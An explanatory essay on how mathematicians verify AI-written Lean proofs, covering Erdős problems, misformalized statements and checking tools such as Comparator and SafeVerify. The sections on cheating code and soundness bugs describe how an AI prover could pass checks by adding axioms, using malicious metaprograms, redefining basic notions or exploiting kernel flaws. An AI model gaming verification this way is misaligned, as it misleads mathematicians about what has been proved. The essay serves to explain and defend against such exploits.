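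According to Tao, nobody had noticed that the later wording made the problem easy until Boris Alexeev gave it to Aristotle in November 2025. Within hours, the system found a proof and wrote it in Lean. Nguyễn (2025) asked in *Erdos 124 AI Solution* whether this was a big deal, and Buzzard answered that someone who knew the Erdős problems first had to confirm that the statement was right. Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős Problems website, confirmed that the proof was correct and that Erdős had posed the problem it solved. But he added that this problem was the easier of two versions, about as hard as a competition problem, and apparently had no bearing on the version in the 1996 paper.

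It isn't certain that Erdős made a mistake. Bloom speculated that Erdős might have had the harder version in mind and "simply miswrote" it. But the 1996 paper by Erdős and his co-authors doesn't mention the easy argument, which Bloom took as weak evidence that they had overlooked it. If they had, Erdős may have meant exactly what he wrote later, and Aristotle would have answered the question he intended.

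The faulty wording was easier to recognize in problem #728. The problem asks how large the gap $a + b - n$ can be if $a!\,b!$ divides $n!\,(a+b-n)!$. Sothanaphan (2026) points out in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* that the gap is easy to make huge unless the problem restricts $a$ and $b$. For example, if $a = n$, both products equal $n!\,b!$ and the gap is $b$, which can be any size. Contributors to the Erdős Problems website reconstructed a question that excluded such solutions.

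In January 2026 Kevin Barreto used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle to answer the reconstructed question with a proof in Lean. It shows that for any constants $0 < C_1 < C_2$ and $0 < \varepsilon < 1/2$, infinitely many triples $(a, b, n)$ satisfy the divisibility condition together with

$$\varepsilon n \le a, b \le (1-\varepsilon)n \quad\text{and}\quad C_1 \log n < a + b - n < C_2 \log n.$$

The upper limit on $a$ and $b$ rules out the trivial case $a = n$. Tao said the problem was solved "more or less autonomously" after feedback on a first attempt, and that the solution fit the spirit of the question as the website's community had reconstructed it. He thought the faulty original wording partly explained why so little had been written about the problem. The number theorist Carl Pomerance later obtained similar results by extending his own earlier work.

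The result does not depend much on how the community excluded the trivial solutions. The proof takes $b$ to be exactly half of $n$ and $a$ only slightly larger, so its examples would satisfy almost any reasonable restriction. The choice of $\log n$ for the gap matters more. Sothanaphan credits Tao with observing that the same method works for gaps up to $e^{c\sqrt{\log n}}$ for some small constant $c$, which eventually exceeds any multiple of $\log n$. The Lean theorem therefore shows that gaps of order $\log n$ occur, but not how large the gap can be.

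## What Tao asks of an AI-written Lean proof

In February 2026 a group of mathematicians posted ten research problems as a challenge called First Proof and held back their own solutions. A day or so before the solutions came out, Tao predicted many claims of AI-generated proofs, "both trustworthy and dubious". He wrote that Lean, used correctly, can give "extremely high confidence" that a proof establishes the desired claim. But if an AI wrote the Lean code without supervision from a Lean expert, the resulting Lean certificate may be "unsatisfactory or even worthless".

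Tao warned that the AI might cheat in its code, either by adding axioms or through "malicious metaprogramming". He also warned that the formal statement might contain a subtle error that lets the AI prove it "on a technicality", especially if an AI had written the statement too. Violeta Hernández had made much the same distinction between cheating and flawed statements in the Zulip Chat Archive in December 2025, after a discussion of bounties for theorems. She suggested using a program called SafeVerify to guard against cheating.

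### Code that cheats

The simplest way to cheat is to declare an axiom that assumes the result. The command `#print axioms` exposes this by listing every axiom a theorem depends on, including those used by its lemmas. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses at most three axioms. One treats two statements as equal when each implies the other, another allows picking an element from any nonempty collection, and the third makes related objects equal once they are grouped into a new type.

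Lean's reference manual calls these three benign. Any other entry needs an explanation. For instance, `sorryAx` means that a proof is incomplete, perhaps because someone wrote `sorry` in a lemma far from the main theorem. Lean's editor would still show its usual check marks beside that theorem.

The list can also change for harmless reasons. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* gives a one-line theorem about even numbers that uses two of the standard axioms in Lean 4.35.0 and all three in 4.36.0, although nobody changed the file. The newer release proves one routine fact differently. A reader should look for axioms outside the standard three and needn't worry about changes among them.

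Metaprograms are programs that produce or change Lean code. They are a normal part of Lean, since every tactic is one. But they run while a file compiles and can do almost anything, including damaging the user's computer. A malicious one could add a theorem that the kernel never checked, which is why the Equational Theories Project ran lean4checker.

A subtler trick leaves the proof valid but changes what the statement means. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, a checklist for people who believe they have proved something, warns that code can override Lean's natural numbers or the basic operations on them. A line can then look like Fermat's Last Theorem but mean something else. lean4checker doesn't catch this, because the kernel is given a valid proof of the altered statement.

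The defense is to write the statement in a separate file that the AI cannot edit, and check the submitted proof against it. SafeVerify works this way. According to its page on Reservoir, Lean's package index, it runs both files through the kernel again and checks that the submitted theorems use only the three standard axioms. By default, it does not recheck the files that these two files import.

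Comparator, a newer tool, also protects against code that attacks the computer doing the checking. A user writes the theorem in a trusted "challenge" file. Comparator builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, which isolates it from the rest of the computer, and exports the result. It then checks the exported proof outside the sandbox with Lean's kernel and, if the user wants, with nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust.

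According to its Reservoir page, Comparator guarantees that a submission that passes every check proves the same statement as the challenge file, uses only permitted axioms and is accepted by the kernel. With nanoda switched on, the guarantee requires only one of the two kernels to be correct. It also assumes that the sandbox is secure.

Lean's manual recommends always using Comparator if a proof might be malicious, and it puts all unreviewed AI-generated proofs in that category. An AI that tried thousands of ways to make a file compile could find a loophole without meaning to deceive anyone.

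### Who writes the challenge file

Lean's manual lists five assumptions that remain after Comparator has approved a proof. Four concern Lean's logic and the software. The fifth is that the challenge file contains no human error or misleading presentation. If someone had put Copilot's mistranslated lemma about $L_n$ into a challenge file, AlphaProof's proof of it could have passed every test, because Comparator compares one formal statement with another, and both statements would have had the wrong exponent.

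It therefore matters who writes the file, because if one AI writes both the challenge and the proof, any misunderstanding will probably appear in both, and the two will match. In his February post, Tao referred readers to guidance from the Erdős Problems website, which had been dealing with AI-generated proofs for several months. He thought much of the guidance applied to other problems too.

According to Feedbagel's *AI-Assisted Mathematical Problem Solving*, Boris Alexeev had Aristotle produce the Lean proof for Erdős problem #367 but wrote the final statement by hand to guard against exploits by the AI. Wouter van Doorn had earlier proposed a disproof that needed a certain identity. Tao gave the identity to Google's Gemini Deep Think, which proved it in about ten minutes, and then spent half an hour making the proof more elementary.

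Some famous results need no new translation because Mathlib already contains formal statements of them. These include Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann hypothesis, and Mathlib's maintainers have checked that both formal statements match the mathematical ones. For a result that Mathlib does not state, the Lean community considers verification incomplete unless a Lean expert can confirm that the formal statement matches the mathematical claim.

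Anthropic's AI-written proof of Fermat's Last Theorem from September 2026 benefited from this. In *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, Asher (2026) reports that the repository's own checks confirm that the code proves Mathlib's statement of the theorem from the standard axioms. Asher then used AI agents to compare selected intermediate results with the papers they came from, and many did not match exactly. Some covered only Frey curves, the curves that a counterexample to Fermat would produce, while the papers proved more general results.

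None of these differences was proof of an error, and the final theorem does not depend on whether its lemmas match the literature. But anyone who wants to reuse one of those lemmas has to read its Lean statement.

In August 2026 Tao announced Palomar, a registry of Lean proofs that he helped build around keeping statements separate from their proofs. He serves on its scientific advisory board. Tao (2026) explains in *Palomar* that a submission needs a short challenge file that people can read, a "solution module" with a proof of any length, and a description of the result in ordinary language. Comparator checks that the solution proves exactly the statement in the challenge file. A large language model then judges whether the ordinary-language description appears to match that statement.

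Tao tried the process on his own formalization of Sendov's conjecture, which concerns how close a polynomial's critical points lie to its zeros. He stressed that the two checks fall well short of peer review for novelty, interest and accuracy.

The language model's check is weaker than an expert's confirmation. Tao missed a rounding division in a lemma he knew well, and a model might miss one too. Palomar also accepts submissions that are entirely AI-generated, so the challenge file and the description could share a mistake. Palomar probably helps most with checking the meaning through the short challenge file, which shows a human reader exactly which part to read.

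### Whether readers can keep up

Formal proofs can now be too long for anyone to read in practice. Thomas Hales proved the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, and led the project that formalized his proof. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, a guest post on Tao's blog, Hales (2026) recalls that the formalization took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. Anthropic's system wrote 13 million lines, about five times the size of Mathlib, for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. At five seconds a line, a person would need about nine years to read them full-time.

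Nobody has to read those lines to trust the theorem, since the kernel checks them. But compiling them takes an unusually powerful computer. Buzzard writes on the Xena blog that his machine ran out of memory, and that he told Anthropic he could not say anything about the proof until he had seen it compile. Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the proof compiled on it.

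A theorem with a long proof can still have a short statement. When an OpenAI model resolved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, its proof in ordinary language was 18 pages, and a later formalization ran to 1.2 million lines. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* attributes the formalization's length mainly to a deep result that the proof used and the formalization had to include. The extra length requires more computation, but a reader who wants to know what the theorem says can skip it.

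The reader has more to check when the statement needs new definitions. Mathlib lacks many of the definitions needed to state the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, so a proposed Lean statement of it relies on over 10,000 lines of additional code. The file for the classification of finite simple groups imports more than 250,000 lines, though a reader needs to check only the roughly 5,600 that contain the definitions. Reading those at a minute a line would take over 90 hours, and the reader would have to know both Lean and the sporadic groups.

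These are extreme cases. Buzzard says that a Lean expert can usually, though not always, tell easily whether a formal statement matches the one in a paper. Such a comparison can reveal that the Lean code leaves out the paper's main theorem, as it does for roughly 38 OpenAI results. For example, Paper 194 claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, in full generality, but the main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4. Buzzard calls that "already an impressive achievement", but it is not the paper's headline result.

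If an expert needed half an hour for each of the 290 results with Lean code, the whole set would take 145 hours, or about a month of work. That looks manageable for a collection of this importance, but nobody has done this reading for most of the papers. In November Buzzard wrote that people had not systematically carried out the tests he recommends, although he had no reason to expect any to fail.

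The workload may not stay manageable. Since AI began finishing Tao's formalization tasks within hours, reviewers have had far less time between statements. Hales describes a project to put "all known math" into formal code, whose founder asks people to imagine a trillion more lines. More than 700 contributors have added just over 100,000 definitions to Mathlib since 2017. If AI systems write new definitions much faster than that, people will have to leave many unread or find a quicker way to check them.

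In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support formalizing mathematics on a large scale but object to doing it as fast as possible. They think a badly run effort would waste resources at best and more likely do "lasting damage".

### When a proof is evidence for its statement

Buzzard treats Axiom's proof of the classification as evidence that its formal statement is right, whereas Aristotle's unexpected proofs about primes made Tao suspect the statements. Both inferences can be reasonable. It depends on how likely a proof would be if the statement were right, compared with how likely it would be if the statement were wrong:

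$$\frac{P(\text{right} \mid \text{proved})}{P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{proved})} = \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})} \times \frac{P(\text{proved} \mid \text{right})}{P(\text{proved} \mid \text{wrong})}.$$

Suppose 95% of formal statements are right (the numbers here are invented). Of the wrong ones, half are false and half are so weak that any prover can prove them. If the prover can prove only one in ten of the correct statements, a proof lowers confidence that the statement is right from 95% to 79%. Tao's theorems about primes were a similar case, because he knew that the real ones were out of reach.

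Now suppose the prover can handle 95% of the correct theorems. A success then raises confidence in the statement to about 97%, and a failure lowers it to about 66%. As provers improve, a failed proof becomes stronger evidence that the statement is wrong. But every wrong statement that does get proved claims too little, and a stronger prover won't remove it. Someone has to find it by reading it or trying to use it.

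### Doubts about Lean itself

Other people worry more about the kernel. Buzzard summarizes their argument that Lean's approval is weak evidence, because Lean has had a soundness bug and may have more, and AI systems look for ways to earn a reward without doing the task. He thinks both this argument and the opposite view, that any paper with Lean code must be correct, go too far. But a soundness bug would be worse than a misformalization in one respect, because a reader could check the statement perfectly and still believe a false theorem.

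Breitner (2026), who works on Lean, writes in *Riemann con leche* that for many years people found very few bugs that affected soundness. In 2026 AI models became very good at finding them, and discoveries spiked briefly in Lean's kernel, the independent checkers and other proof assistants. Breitner had not seen an AI agent try to exploit such a bug without being asked, only "publicity stunts" that made it look as if one had.

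That record may not last. In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?*, Max and Thomas have bet $256 on whether a proof that passes Comparator will be found to exploit a flaw in Lean. Max expects this to happen, and Thomas does not. They agree that it would indicate serious misalignment in the model and show that Lean urgently needed strengthening, since its designers did not originally build it to keep out malicious agents.

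Programmers can do a lot about this risk without understanding the theorem. They can run a proof through several independent checkers, so that a false one gets through only if all of them miss the error. Breitner counts 36 checkers in the Lean Kernel Arena, a public collection. He also wrote `con-leche`, a checker with a formal proof that it accepts only valid proofs. People used `con-leche` to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge published in November.

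A flaw in the logic itself would affect every correct checker. Hales offers some reassurance by citing a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner, which shows how to translate a version of the type theory behind Lean into standard set theory with added assumptions about very large sets. A contradiction in that version would therefore imply one in the extended set theory, which mathematicians have studied for decades.

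So far, audits have found more problems in the wording of claims than in the kernel. Artificial Wasteland applied Buzzard's questions to the 26 Lean files behind its own web pages. Six kernels accepted all 26 files, but thirteen statements on the pages claimed more than the files proved. As with the OpenAI papers, the faults were in the descriptions of the theorems. A reader who relied on those descriptions and the words "checked in Lean" would have been misled, even though Lean worked correctly. This is a small sample from one site.

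### A correct proof that nobody understands

Tao treats understanding as a separate requirement. In a November 2025 discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive, he distinguished the proof that mathematical work produces from the understanding people traditionally gain while doing it. A machine can produce the proof without anyone gaining the understanding. In a later post, he described a move from "proof scarcity" to "proof abundance" and a growing mismatch between generating proofs, verifying them and digesting them. He saw an early sign of this mismatch in First Proof, which drew more potentially viable solutions than experts or automated tools could readily verify or digest.

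Lean helps verify proofs, but people who know the subject still have to digest them. The same people are needed to check the formal statements, because noticing that a proof is suspiciously easy takes a sense of how hard the theorem should be. If mathematicians collect verified results faster than they understand them, fewer readers will have that sense.
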